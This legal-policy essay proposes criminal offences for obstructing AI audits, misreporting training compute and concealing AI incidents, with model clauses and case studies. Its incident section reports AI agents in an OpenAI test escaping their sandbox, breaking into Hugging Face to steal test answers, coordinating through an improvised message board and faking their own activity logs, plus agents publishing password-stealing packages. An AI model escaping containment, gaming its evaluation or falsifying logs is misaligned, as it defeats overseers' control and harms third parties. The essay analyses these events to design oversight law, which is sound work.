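Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for audits. They think an audit at the second level, the highest they consider feasible now, could catch careless safety practices but not an undisclosed training run. Because access alone won't reveal everything, the law has to punish lying to auditors as well as denying them access.

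The outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach shows how narrow voluntary access can be. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could answer only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report. OpenAI breached no duty to provide access, because the investigation was voluntary. If a law had required the audit, the investigators could have argued that they reasonably needed access to the model.

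### Which conduct counts

The offence should cover both refusal and delay, because a developer that keeps postponing access can defeat an audit as completely as one that refuses it. Under the British phrase "without delay", a jury must decide how long is too long. A written demand with a deadline is easier to enforce, and the deadline can depend on whether the auditor wants one document or a month of tests.

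The offence of giving false answers should also cover misleading ones, such as when Company A gives an accurate figure but only for its first run. The law should also require that the falsehood mattered to the audit, so that giving a wrong job title in an interview is not a crime.

The ban on destroying records should cover altering and hiding them. It should also cover a manager who deliberately lets an automatic deletion continue after learning of an audit. Otherwise, a company could schedule the deletion in advance and claim that nobody acted to destroy the records.

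The SEC lists several kinds of pressure on auditors: offering them bribes or future work, threatening to cancel their contracts, having a troublesome partner removed, and blackmail. It accepts that companies often replace auditors for legitimate reasons, so replacing one breaks its rule only when someone does it to influence the audit. Protecting auditors from such pressure matters for AI because developers will hire many of their own auditors. The offence should also protect the developer's staff. A manager who tells engineers they will lose their bonuses if they talk to the auditors is obstructing the audit as much as one who bribes the auditor.

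Finally, a developer might present auditors with a model materially different from the one in use, much as Volkswagen's cars behaved differently in the laboratory than on the road. The law should describe this conduct in general terms, because a list of technical methods would soon be out of date. Some differences are innocent, since developers update their models often and an auditor may ask for a version without safeguards. The offence should therefore cover only developers who knowingly present a materially different model without telling the auditor.

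### Knowledge and reasonable excuse

The British offence covers false statements made recklessly as well as knowingly, so it would catch a manager who suspects that the list of training runs is incomplete and signs it anyway. There is a good argument for including recklessness, because senior managers can often avoid learning details. But auditors of a frontier model will ask about matters that even experts find uncertain, and staff who fear prosecution for a risky answer may give no useful answer. Knowledge is therefore the better standard for a crime, as long as it includes wilful blindness. Civil penalties can deal with other reckless or careless answers.

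Refusal needs a different test because it is nearly always deliberate. Many British offences apply only to someone who acts "without reasonable excuse". Sincerity alone does not make an excuse reasonable. In 2009 the House of Lords held that wanting to annoy his guards did not give a prisoner a reasonable excuse for collecting information useful to terrorists. A chief executive who turns auditors away because he sincerely thinks them incompetent should not have one either. To keep the offence fair, the accused should only have to point to some evidence of an excuse, and the prosecutor should then have to disprove it.

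A security restriction is a reasonable excuse if the auditors can still do their work. Brundage and colleagues mention export controls, which may prevent foreign nationals from seeing certain information. A company could then ask for a different auditor but could not cancel the audit.

Trade secrets justify conditions on an auditor's access but not a refusal to give it. Section 499 of the *Companies Act 2006* has an exception for legal privilege but none for trade secrets, and British companies show their auditors confidential contracts and prices. For model weights, the main condition would be that auditors examine them on the developer's premises.

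Honest technical disagreement should not lead to prosecution. The SEC says it does not intend to punish people for reasonable mistakes or for actively debating accounting questions. Company A might tell its auditors about both training runs and argue that the second produced a new model. The auditors could reject the argument, but they would have the facts to judge it. If Company A mentioned only the first run, it could not later defend its silence as a technical opinion.

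### Warrants for business premises

The Fourth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution, which bans unreasonable searches, protects businesses as well as homes. In *See v. City of Seattle* (1967), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a man who had refused to let a fire inspector into his locked warehouse without a warrant. Inspectors can get a warrant more easily than police investigating a crime, because inspectors do not need to suspect a particular violation if they chose the business under a neutral inspection plan.

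Closely regulated industries are an exception to the warrant requirement. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the US Supreme Court allowed police to inspect a car junkyard without a warrant. It required a substantial public interest, a need for warrantless inspections, and a statute that limits inspectors' powers tightly enough to substitute for a warrant.

An AI authority should not count on this exception. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court struck down a city law that made it a crime for hotels to refuse to show police their guest registers on demand. It said it had recognised only four closely regulated industries: alcohol sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards. The government could argue that frontier AI is much more dangerous than hotels, but the AI industry lacks a long history of close regulation.

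The Los Angeles law was defective because it gave a hotel owner no chance to ask a neutral decision-maker to review the demand before risking arrest. The Court noted that police who suspected tampering could guard the register during the review. An AI law can likewise let Company A challenge a demand while its logs remain sealed.

Using private auditors would not necessarily avoid these limits. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the US Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug and alcohol tests that private railway companies carried out under federal rules. A court might well treat an AI verifier with legal powers the same way. The EU's top court held in *Deutsche Bahn* (2015) that the European Commission may inspect a company without a warrant if a court can review the inspection afterwards.

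### Silence and legal privilege

An American company cannot refuse to hand over its records by claiming a right against self-incrimination. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court applied this rule even to the president and sole shareholder of two small companies. He had to produce their records although doing so might incriminate him, but prosecutors could not tell the jury that he had handed them over. An employee can still refuse to answer questions if the answers might incriminate him personally.

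European law makes a similar distinction. British inspectors questioned Ernest Saunders, the former chief executive of the brewer Guinness, about a takeover, and he could have been punished for refusing to answer. In *Saunders v United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights held that prosecutors' use of his answers made his trial unfair. The court distinguished compelled answers from material that exists whether or not the suspect cooperates, such as documents seized under a warrant. Company A's logs fall into the second category.

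The EU's top court went further in *DB v Consob* (2021). Consob, Italy's securities regulator, had fined a man €50,000 for refusing to answer questions in an insider-dealing inquiry. The court held that an individual may stay silent when his answers could expose him to criminal liability or to a fine severe enough to count as criminal. But this right does not excuse refusing to attend the hearing or using delaying tactics. Companies have less protection. Under the *Orkem* judgment of 1989, a company must give the European Commission facts and documents, though it does not have to admit that it broke the law.

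Under section 499, by contrast, staff must answer the auditor, but prosecutors may not use the answers against them in a criminal trial, except to prove that they lied. Someone who misleads an auditor therefore remains liable for doing so, and the ICAEW piece is unfair to call the rule a "get out of jail free" card. The rule does make other charges harder to prove, but getting a truthful answer about a dangerous model may be more urgent than obtaining a confession for a prosecution.

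Legal privilege protects confidential communications between lawyers and their clients, but not the underlying facts. Company A cannot make a training log privileged by emailing it to a lawyer. In England, privilege applies even when a regulator demands documents. *A v B & Anor* (2020, National Archives) quotes an earlier ruling that an auditor under investigation need not hand over privileged documents, whether the privilege belongs to the auditor or to a client.

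Developers in the United States face a greater risk, because most courts there hold that a company gives up the privilege when it shows a lawyer's advice to an outside auditor. Company A might therefore withhold advice about its second run so that people who later sue the company can't obtain it. An AI law could provide that showing a document to a required auditor does not give up privilege, or it could exclude privileged documents from the audit. Excluding them is simpler, and the auditors would lose little as long as they could see the logs.

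### A model clause

The clause below applies these choices to a national AI authority. Its penalties would be heavier for deception (paragraph 2) than for refusal (paragraph 3).

1. In this section, "auditor" means anyone carrying out an audit of a frontier developer that a law requires or the authority orders.
2. A person, including a developer, commits an offence if, knowing that an audit is under way or expected, the person:
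   - (a) gives the auditor information that the person knows to be false or misleading in a material respect;
   - (b) destroys, alters or hides a record, or lets its deletion continue, in order to keep it from the auditor;
   - (c) threatens, punishes or rewards anyone in order to distort what they tell the auditor or what the auditor reports; or
   - (d) presents a model for examination, knowing that it differs materially from the one the auditor asked for, without telling the auditor.
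3. A developer commits an offence if, without reasonable excuse, it fails to give access by the date in an access notice. So does anyone who directs that failure.
4. The authority may issue an access notice for anything an auditor reasonably needs. The developer may ask a court to review the notice before its date. While the court considers it, the developer commits no offence under paragraph 3 if it keeps the material sealed and unaltered.
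5. A developer has a reasonable excuse if it promptly offers other terms that meet a real security need and let the auditor do the same work.
6. A person commits no offence under paragraph 2(a) if they correct the information before the auditor relies on it and before they learn that anyone doubts it.
7. Nobody has to disclose legally privileged communications, and no individual has to answer a question if the answer might incriminate them.

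Paragraph 4 prevents private auditors from invoking the criminal law on their own. An auditor who meets resistance must persuade the authority to issue a notice, and many disputes should end before it does. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors should draw adverse conclusions from an unjustified refusal, as financial auditors do, and that independent mediators should settle disagreements quickly.

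### The clause applied to four cases

Suppose Company A wipes the logs of its second run after the authority announces an audit. Paragraph 2(b) applies if the prosecutor proves that someone wanted to keep the logs from the auditors, even if the logs would have shown that the model was safe. The defence that this was a routine quarterly clear-out fails if a manager knew that the auditors needed the logs and let the deletion continue so that the auditors would not see them. An engineer who ran the deletion script without knowing about the audit is not guilty. Someone who deleted the logs a year earlier, when no audit was expected, is not guilty either, though the deletion could breach a standing duty to keep logs.

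Suppose instead that the company keeps its logs but tells the auditors to wait two weeks for security clearance. There is no offence if the access notice allows a month, but if it allows three days, the company needs an excuse. It probably has one if it starts the checks at once, seals the logs, and in the meantime gives the auditors whatever they can see without clearance. The excuse is much weaker if the company normally clears its own contractors in two days, or doesn't mention the checks until the auditors arrive. If someone uses the two weeks to alter the logs, paragraph 2(b) applies even if the delay was reasonable.

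The third case is a refusal to hand over model weights. An auditor who only wants to check the compute figure probably does not need them, so the authority should not issue a notice. An auditor testing whether someone could remove the model's safeguards may need to modify the weights, but can usually do so on the company's own computers. Company A then has a reasonable excuse for refusing to let a copy leave the building if it offers a secure room, enough computing power and tests that its staff cannot watch, but not if it only lets the auditor type questions into the finished product. If the company and the auditor disagree about whether the secure room is good enough, the court can decide while a copy of the weights stays sealed. Sealing a copy should be enough, because barring the company from using the model would cut off the millions of customers who rely on it.

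In the last case, an auditor asks an engineer to say who wrote the deletion script, and she declines to answer. She commits no offence, because paragraph 3 places the duty to give access on the developer. Paragraph 7 would protect her anyway if she wrote the script herself and knew its purpose. The company must still produce the script and the records of who ran it, and make available any other employee who can explain it. If the engineer says that a disk failed, knowing that this is false, paragraph 2(a) applies, because her right to stay silent does not allow her to lie. If she stays silent because her manager threatened to fire her, the manager is guilty under paragraph 2(c), but a lawyer who merely tells her that she may decline to answer is not.

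Her silence could still leave the auditors without an important fact, especially if only she knew what the second run was for. American law lets the government compel her to answer if it promises not to use her answers, or any evidence they lead to, against her. The authority would then learn what happened to the logs but might be unable to prosecute her for wiping them.

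## How should hiding or misreporting compute be defined as an offence?

A compute offence should punish a developer for knowingly giving a false account of its training, not for miscalculating the total compute. Engineers can only estimate training compute, and honest estimates for the same model can differ by 30% or more. The offence needs a duty to report compute, which California's law and the FRONTIER Act both lack. Under such a duty, Company A would have committed the offence when it filed its false figure, before anyone announced an audit.

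### Counting the operations

Engineers can calculate compute from the hardware:

compute = chips × operations per second × share of capacity used × seconds

Suppose Company A trains its model on 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second. It uses 40% of their capacity, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. A run of 90 days lasts 7,776,000 seconds, so the total is

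20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 6.2 × 10^25 operations.

Two such runs on one model total about 1.24 × 10^26, which is above the threshold. On these chips, the first of Company A's actual runs (7 × 10^25) would take about 101 days and the second (5 × 10^25) about 72.

Engineers can also estimate training compute from the model's design. For a language model, a common approximation is six times the number of weights, times the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. Training a model with a trillion weights on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, the same as Company A's two runs together.

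Either method can produce a large error. Many models use only some of their weights for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion per token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. An engineer who entered all 671 billion weights would get 6 × 10^25, which is 18 times too high and would wrongly place the model above the EU's threshold.

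In the hardware method, the least certain number is usually the share of the chips' capacity that was used. If Company A's engineers assumed 33% instead of 40%, their total for both runs would fall from 1.2 × 10^26 to 9.9 × 10^25, just below the threshold. At 50%, it would be 1.5 × 10^26. Chips work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so an engineer who copies the wrong speed from a data sheet may double or halve the result.

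### Allowing for honest error

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept either method. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the estimate must be accurate to within 30%, and the developer must keep a record of how it reached the figure.

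A 30% margin allows any estimate between 8.4 × 10^25 and 1.56 × 10^26 operations for a true total of 1.2 × 10^26. An American threshold of 10^26 lies inside this range. With the same margin, a developer could honestly place any model of up to about 1.43 × 10^26 operations below the threshold.

A criminal law should tolerate at least as much error as a civil one, but the margin should protect only mistakes. A manager who knows that the total is 1.2 × 10^26 and files 9.9 × 10^25 has lied, even though her figure is only 17.5% too low. If the margin were a complete defence, developers could deliberately subtract up to 30% from every figure. An engineer who sincerely files a figure 60% too low has committed no crime, though a jury may doubt the engineer's sincerity. Company A's figure was about 42% too low because it left out a run that its managers knew about.

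A developer also has less excuse for a wrong compute figure after training than before it, because engineers have to guess in advance how often chips will fail but can later look up how many tokens the model processed.

The law can avoid many disputes by requiring reports to state the type and number of chips, the dates of each run and the amount of data, as well as the estimated total compute, because it is easier to prove that a run was left out than that an assumption was unreasonable.

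Starting the reporting duty below the threshold for the heavier duties would also help. If those begin at 10^26, the law could require developers to report any model they estimate at 7 × 10^25 or more, the lowest estimate a 30% margin allows for a model at the threshold. The authority could then check the borderline cases itself.

### What belongs in the total

Company A may admit every operation and still argue that some of them do not count. The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, counts the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification". That covers most later training, but Company A's second run may have continued the first, which is not obviously fine-tuning. The second run may not be a "substantial modification" either, because the bill defines that as a significant change in how a frontier model is deployed,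 and Company A's model was not yet a frontier model when the run began. A court would probably count the run anyway, but a criminal statute should leave no doubt. It could count all training of the same weights, whenever it happens.

Another difficulty is that in reinforcement learning, where a model improves by trying tasks and receiving scores, producing answers may take far more operations than learning from them. If producing answers took 80% of the operations in Company A's second run, and the law didn't count them, the total would be 8 × 10^25 operations instead of 1.2 × 10^26. The American bill includes "computing for" reinforcement learning, which probably covers both activities.

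Developers also use existing models to write training data for new ones. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the EU counts the compute used to generate this data. The American bill does not mention it. A developer could therefore accurately report different compute figures for the same model to the EU and the US.

Read literally, the American definition might also turn a small firm into a frontier developer for lightly fine-tuning a huge downloaded model. The EU's guidelines avoid this by using a relative threshold. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a company that modifies another's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Company A's second run used 71% of the compute of its first, so an outside company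 that did the same work would have had a provider's duties.

Finally, the law must specify when to treat related companies as one. The FRONTIER Act adds affiliates together when it measures revenue and AI spending, but has no such rule for compute. Its emergency orders bind a developer's affiliates and extend to models that anyone makes by modifying the original, merging it with another model or training in substantial part on its outputs. The drafters could have used similar language to define the compute total.

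The bill's definition of an affiliate also appears to leave out a subsidiary that the developer owns directly, because it covers companies that control one another "through an intermediary". A court might correct this in a civil case, but the error matters more in a criminal case, where judges tend to resolve real doubts about a statute in favour of the accused.

### Splitting one run into several

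The same problem arose in banking long before AI. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and they must add together the transactions they know a customer made on the same day. Some customers try to avoid the report by spreading a large payment over several days or banks. Section 5324 of Title 31 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime to split a transaction to evade the report, even if the money was obtained legally.

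Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Nevada casino $160,000 after losing at blackjack. He returned with $100,000 in cash, and the casino told him it would have to report any cash payment above $10,000. It then lent him a limousine, and he went from bank to bank buying cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each.

In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court reversed Ratzlaf's conviction by five votes to four. The law at the time punished only wilful violations, so the majority held that prosecutors had to prove Ratzlaf knew it was illegal to split the payment. Proving that he wanted to avoid the reports was not enough. Justice Ginsburg observed that people may split cash for reasons that are not wicked. For example, a shopkeeper might make two small deposits a week instead of one large one to lower the chance of a tax audit.

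Congress removed the wilfulness requirement later that year. Prosecutors must still prove that the accused knew of the reporting duty and meant to evade it, but they no longer have to prove that he knew splitting was a crime. The usual maximum sentence is five years in prison.

This lower standard has also caused problems. In 2013 federal tax agents seized about $33,000 from Carole Hinders, who ran a cash-only restaurant in Iowa and deposited her takings in small amounts. They had no evidence that the money came from a crime, and eventually returned it. In 2019 Congress barred the tax agency from making such seizures unless the money came from a crime or the owner had split up the deposits to hide a crime.

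For frontier developers, purpose is still a better test than knowledge of the law. They have lawyers, and requiring knowledge of the law would reward a company for not consulting them. But an offence of splitting should apply only where a developer divides something that was a single whole, as Ratzlaf did when he divided the payment of a single debt. A developer that trains a smaller model to avoid paperwork has not split anything, even if an email shows that this was its motive.

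Developers may also have good reasons to divide a single training effort. One data centre may be too small, or engineers may want to test a model before they spend more on it. The prosecutor should therefore have to prove that the company would not have divided the work if there had been no reporting duty. If Company A paused after the first run because its customers needed a product, and resumed because they wanted a better one, it did not split the work illegally, but it still had to report the total.

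If the law counts all training of the same weights, a developer cannot avoid the limit by pausing between runs, and a developer that conceals the second run has filed a false report. The separate anti-splitting offence therefore matters mainly when several companies divide a project so that no single model or company appears to exceed the limit.

### The developer and the cloud provider

Many developers rent their chips from cloud providers, which could also report to the authority. ControlAI's British draft would require designated suppliers to keep registers of their customers' compute. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models with potential for malicious cyber activity. The department had not finished that rule either when President Trump revoked President Biden's order.

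A provider knows less than its customer. Company A's two runs would occupy its 20,000 chips for about 83 million chip-hours in total. From that number, the provider could calculate that the chips performed at most 3 × 10^26 operations. It could not tell that Company A used 40% of the capacity, or whether the chips were training a model or answering customers' questions. It also might not know that two jobs, months apart, involved the same weights.

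The developer should therefore report the compute used for each model, and the provider should record the chip-hours it sold to each customer. Company A's first run accounts for about 49 million of the 83 million chip-hours. The authority has reason to ask about the remainder, but it does not prove that there was a second run, because Company A might have used the chips for something else.

A cloud provider that keeps accurate records should not be guilty of its customer's lie. It should be guilty only if it knowingly falsifies its records or destroys them to keep them from the authority. Like a bank, it should also add together the accounts of customers it knows are acting as one, and face a civil penalty if it carelessly fails to do so. If Company A owns its chips, no cloud provider can report on it, and the authority has to rely on whoever sold or installed the hardware.

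### The Supermicro prosecution

No prosecutor has yet charged a developer with misreporting training compute. The closest criminal case concerns hidden hardware. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment against three people linked to Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), an American server maker that is not itself a defendant. They charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom they call a "fixer".

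In *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang directed a company in Southeast Asia to order servers containing advanced chips as if for its own use. A shipping firm allegedly repacked many of these servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China without the export licence that American law requires. The Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025, and about $510 million worth allegedly went to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025.

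Supermicro's own compliance staff became suspicious. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) describes allegations that the staff paused shipments and began audits, and that Liaw and Chang worked to get shipments resumed. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made the intermediary appear to have enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

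For a company audit in August 2025, the defendants allegedly filled a rented warehouse with thousands of non-working replica servers. Prosecutors say some of these replicas reappeared for a US Commerce Department inspection that December. Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers onto the replicas, and surveillance cameras recorded the work. The indictment also accuses Sun of making false statements to the Commerce officer, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026).

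Each defendant faced three conspiracy charges. Conspiring to violate export controls carries up to 20 years in prison. Conspiring to smuggle goods out of the United States and conspiring to defraud the United States carry up to five years each.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to the three original charges and a fourth count of obstruction of justice. Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, reports that the plea was part of a deal with prosecutors and that a judge will sentence him in September 2027. The plea establishes his guilt on those counts but not anyone else's.

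Liaw has pleaded not guilty. The court moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer revealed that a grand jury had demanded documents from Supermicro. Chang had not appeared in court by October. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*, reports that an investigation led by the company's independent directors found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the alleged scheme. An earlier internal investigation, in 2024, examined 11 export transactions and found no sign that anyone was evading the controls, although according to the indictment the scheme was already under way.

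The wider investigation continues. In December 2026 The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas* reported that prosecutors had asked Nvidia, which made the chips, for information about the alleged diversion. Prosecutors regard Nvidia as a witness. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) cites a government statement that prosecutors have charged 17 people in six separate chip-smuggling investigations.

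#### Why prosecutors charged export crimes and fraud

American law does not limit how many AI chips a company may own, and no general rule requires owners to report where their chips are. The alleged scheme was illegal because the servers went to China without a licence. Prosecutors don't have to show that anyone there used them to build a weapon or train a dangerous model. Congress set a much higher maximum sentence for the export charge than for the other two.

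The fraud charge fits the alleged deception of the Commerce Department because it covers agreements to obstruct a lawful government function by deceit. Misleading Supermicro's compliance staff in the August audit would probably not have been a federal crime by itself, because they are not government officials, but prosecutors can use it as evidence of the conspiracy.

Company A exported nothing, so a prosecutor could not charge it with the most serious of these crimes. If the company had filled a room with dummy servers to hide how many chips it was using, the prosecutor could still bring the fraud charge, but only if the company had agreed with someone to deceive a federal agency. A new offence should therefore cover misleading objects as well as false statements, since someone can lead an inspector past a row of fake servers without saying anything untrue.

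### Is compute the right trigger?

Critics object to basing criminal liability on a compute threshold because they consider compute a poor measure of danger. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. DeepSeek-V3 was trained with about a third of the compute set as the EU's threshold, yet matched leading American models of its time on many tests. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies AI trends, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that continued for three years, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using about 4.4 × 10^24.

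The FRONTIER Act would adapt poorly if small models became dangerous. It would require a Commerce Department official to review the threshold at least every two years, but the official could only raise it, so Congress would have to change the law to lower it. The bill treats developers fairly when the threshold rises, since a new threshold could take effect only after 180 days and would apply only to later duties. A company could not use an increase to escape a penalty for an earlier false report.

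Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies instead of models in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). A company that spent more than a set amount on AI research and development would have duties whatever the size of its models. Company A hid its second run because the run took its model over a compute threshold. If its duties had depended on its spending instead, it would have had less reason to lie about compute, and accountants already know how to check spending.

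However, a spending test can miss a company that concentrates on one large model. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, Company A's 83 million chip-hours would cost about $170 million, well below the $1 billion over three years that triggers the FRONTIER Act's annual audit duty. Companies can also disguise spending or move it to a partner. The authority also cannot use a spending test to decide which of a company's models to examine first.

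Defenders of compute thresholds, such as Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), reply that the threshold is only a first filter. An oversight offence needs it only for that purpose, because the crime is lying, whether or not the model is dangerous. The objection is much stronger against a law that presumes danger from compute alone or imprisons someone merely for exceeding a limit.

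A spending test and a compute test work best together. Companies that spend above a set amount could report their largest models each year, however much compute those models used, and smaller companies could report any model near the compute threshold. The large companies, which probably train most frontier models, would then gain little by reporting a model just above the compute threshold as just below it.

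### A model clause

The clause below combines these rules. It leaves the amount of spending to the legislature.

1. A developer must report each model that it estimates to have taken at least 7 × 10^25 operations to train. A developer whose AI spending exceeds the legal limit must also report the five largest models it trained each year.
2. The report must list every training run, with its dates, location and chips, and explain how the developer estimated the total. All training of the same weights counts, whoever carries it out.
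3. A person, including a developer, commits an offence if the person:
   - (a) gives the authority a report or record about compute, knowing that it is false or misleading in a material respect;
   - (b) uses equipment or records to mislead the authority about how much compute a developer has or uses; or
   - (c) knowing of the duty in paragraph 1, divides a single training project in order to evade it, when the person would not otherwise have divided it.
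4. A supplier must keep records of the chip-hours it provides to each customer for five years. It commits an offence if it knowingly falsifies these records, or destroys them to keep them from the authority.
5. Nobody commits an offence by making an honest estimate, by choosing to train a smaller model, or by correcting a report before learning that anyone doubts it.

Company A is guilty under paragraph 3(a) because it left out a run it knew about. The two runs are above the reporting line whether they total 9.9 × 10^25 or 1.2 × 10^26 operations, so the offence does not depend on which figure is right. If Company A had listed both runs and assumed it used 33% of its chips' capacity, the authority could correct the estimate, but there would be no crime unless someone at the company knew the assumption was false.

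## How should hiding an incident be defined as an offence?

An incident offence should punish a developer that knows a listed event has happened and deliberately fails to report it in time. This is harder to draft than an offence of lying, because silence leaves no dated statement by an identifiable person that a jury can compare with the facts. Companies also tell the government nothing about most of what happens in their laboratories. The statute therefore has to define the event, when the company knows enough to be obliged to report it, and the deadline. Company A did not lie about its model's escape, so its guilt depends entirely on those three definitions.

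### Which events count

By July 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the European Union required reports of incidents involving general-purpose AI. California followed in January 2026. Its statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, and this results in death or injury.
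- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same list.

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 was the first serious test of these definitions. OpenAI (2026) explains that it was measuring how well its models could hack, with the usual safeguards switched off. The test environment's only link to the outside was a service for installing software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test answers and broke in to get them. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, about 1,200 AI agents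 found a message board that other agents had improvised, and 700 joined the attack.

A California official told legislators in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Nobody had died or been injured. The deception category came closest, because some agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. But that category excludes behaviour during an evaluation designed to elicit it, and KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* applies that exclusion to OpenAI's test. That is debatable, because OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking, not deception of its own staff. The condition about catastrophic risk is a bigger obstacle. Experts could honestly disagree about whether the faked logs met it, and a criminal court would then have to acquit.

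The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* argues that EU law might not have required a report either. The AI Act's list of serious incidents was written for finished AI systems, not for the models inside them. The only item that plausibly fits the breach is serious harm to property, which appears to mean physical property. The Act also generally covers only models on the European market, and the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype. But a second model in the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, went on sale on 9 July, two days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

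The European Commission's guidelines partly fill the gap by treating a serious cybersecurity breach as a serious incident, as does a voluntary code of practice that OpenAI has signed. OpenAI reported the breach to the Commission's AI Office, but it did not report an incident in May in which its agents flooded a public software registry with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords. The institute wants regulators to read the Act in light of its purpose, so that such events count as serious incidents. That is sensible for regulators, but a criminal court should not convict a manager because of a non-binding guideline that goes beyond the statute's wording.

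American proposals go further. The FRONTIER Act would treat a loss of control as an incident even if no one is injured, though it does not define "loss of control". Another House bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would cover models that attempt to evade human oversight, according to PYMNTS. Read literally, that includes failed attempts, which a developer running thousands of tests might see every day. A duty this broad could lead to over-reporting. In Britain, bank staff risk up to five years in prison for not reporting suspected money laundering, and businesses filed about 860,000 reports of suspicious activity in the year to March 2023, far more than the police could investigate.

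The offence needs to be defined by events that engineers can observe. The Institute for Law & AI recommends that California require a report whenever a model gets around its developer's controls, a model carries out a cyberattack on its own, or someone copies unreleased weights, whether or not harm follows. It also recommends covering all of a frontier developer's models, because public data are not enough to confirm that the prototype was trained with more than 10^26 operations. The governor has ordered officials to propose a new definition, and The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI supports a stronger law.

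### When the clock starts

California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after "discovering" it. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act give them 72 hours after they learn facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. In New York, the 72 hours can also start when the developer determines that an incident has happened, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The EU Act's "without undue delay" is too vague to define a crime, but the code of practice allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

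When a reporting deadline starts can matter more than how many days it allows. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI's technical report on the incident. In May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to agents using the message board to move through the network, and decided the test could continue. OpenAI did not detect the suspicious activity that led it to Hugging Face until 19 July.

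The table shows when a report would have been due if each rule had applied to the incident.

| Rule | Time allowed | Due if the clock began on 27 June | Due if it began on 19 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, New York, FRONTIER Act | 72 hours | 30 June | 22 July |
| EU code of practice | 5 days | 2 July | 24 July |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | 7 days | 4 July | 26 July |
| California | 15 days | 12 July | 3 August |

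With a 72-hour deadline running from 27 June, a report would have been due 11 days before the attack on Hugging Face began. California's deadline would have fallen in the middle of the attack. OpenAI made its public statement on 21 July, before every deadline in the last column.

OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response. Under a reasonable-belief test, the reporting deadline would have kept running despite the staff's decision to continue, because the test depends on what a competent person would have concluded from the facts. That rule is fair for a civil penalty but harsh for a crime, since an engineer who misreads an alert is careless at worst. A prosecutor would need to know what the staff understood at the time. Mission Local reports that the outside investigators OpenAI let in agreed not to examine whether the company had acted properly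 on what it knew, and when.

American product safety law offers a more precise example. A company must report a product within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably supports the conclusion that it is dangerous. The regulator's rules normally allow ten working days to investigate an unclear case, and presume that the chief executive learns of information no more than five days after an employee who can see its significance. Ten working days is too long when an AI model is still outside its developer's control, but an AI law could likewise specify whose knowledge counts. It could also accept an incomplete first report, as the EU does for high-risk AI systems, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). The facts can take time to establish; a week after its first statement, OpenAI was still finding other accounts that its models had used.

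### Joe Sullivan and the Uber breach

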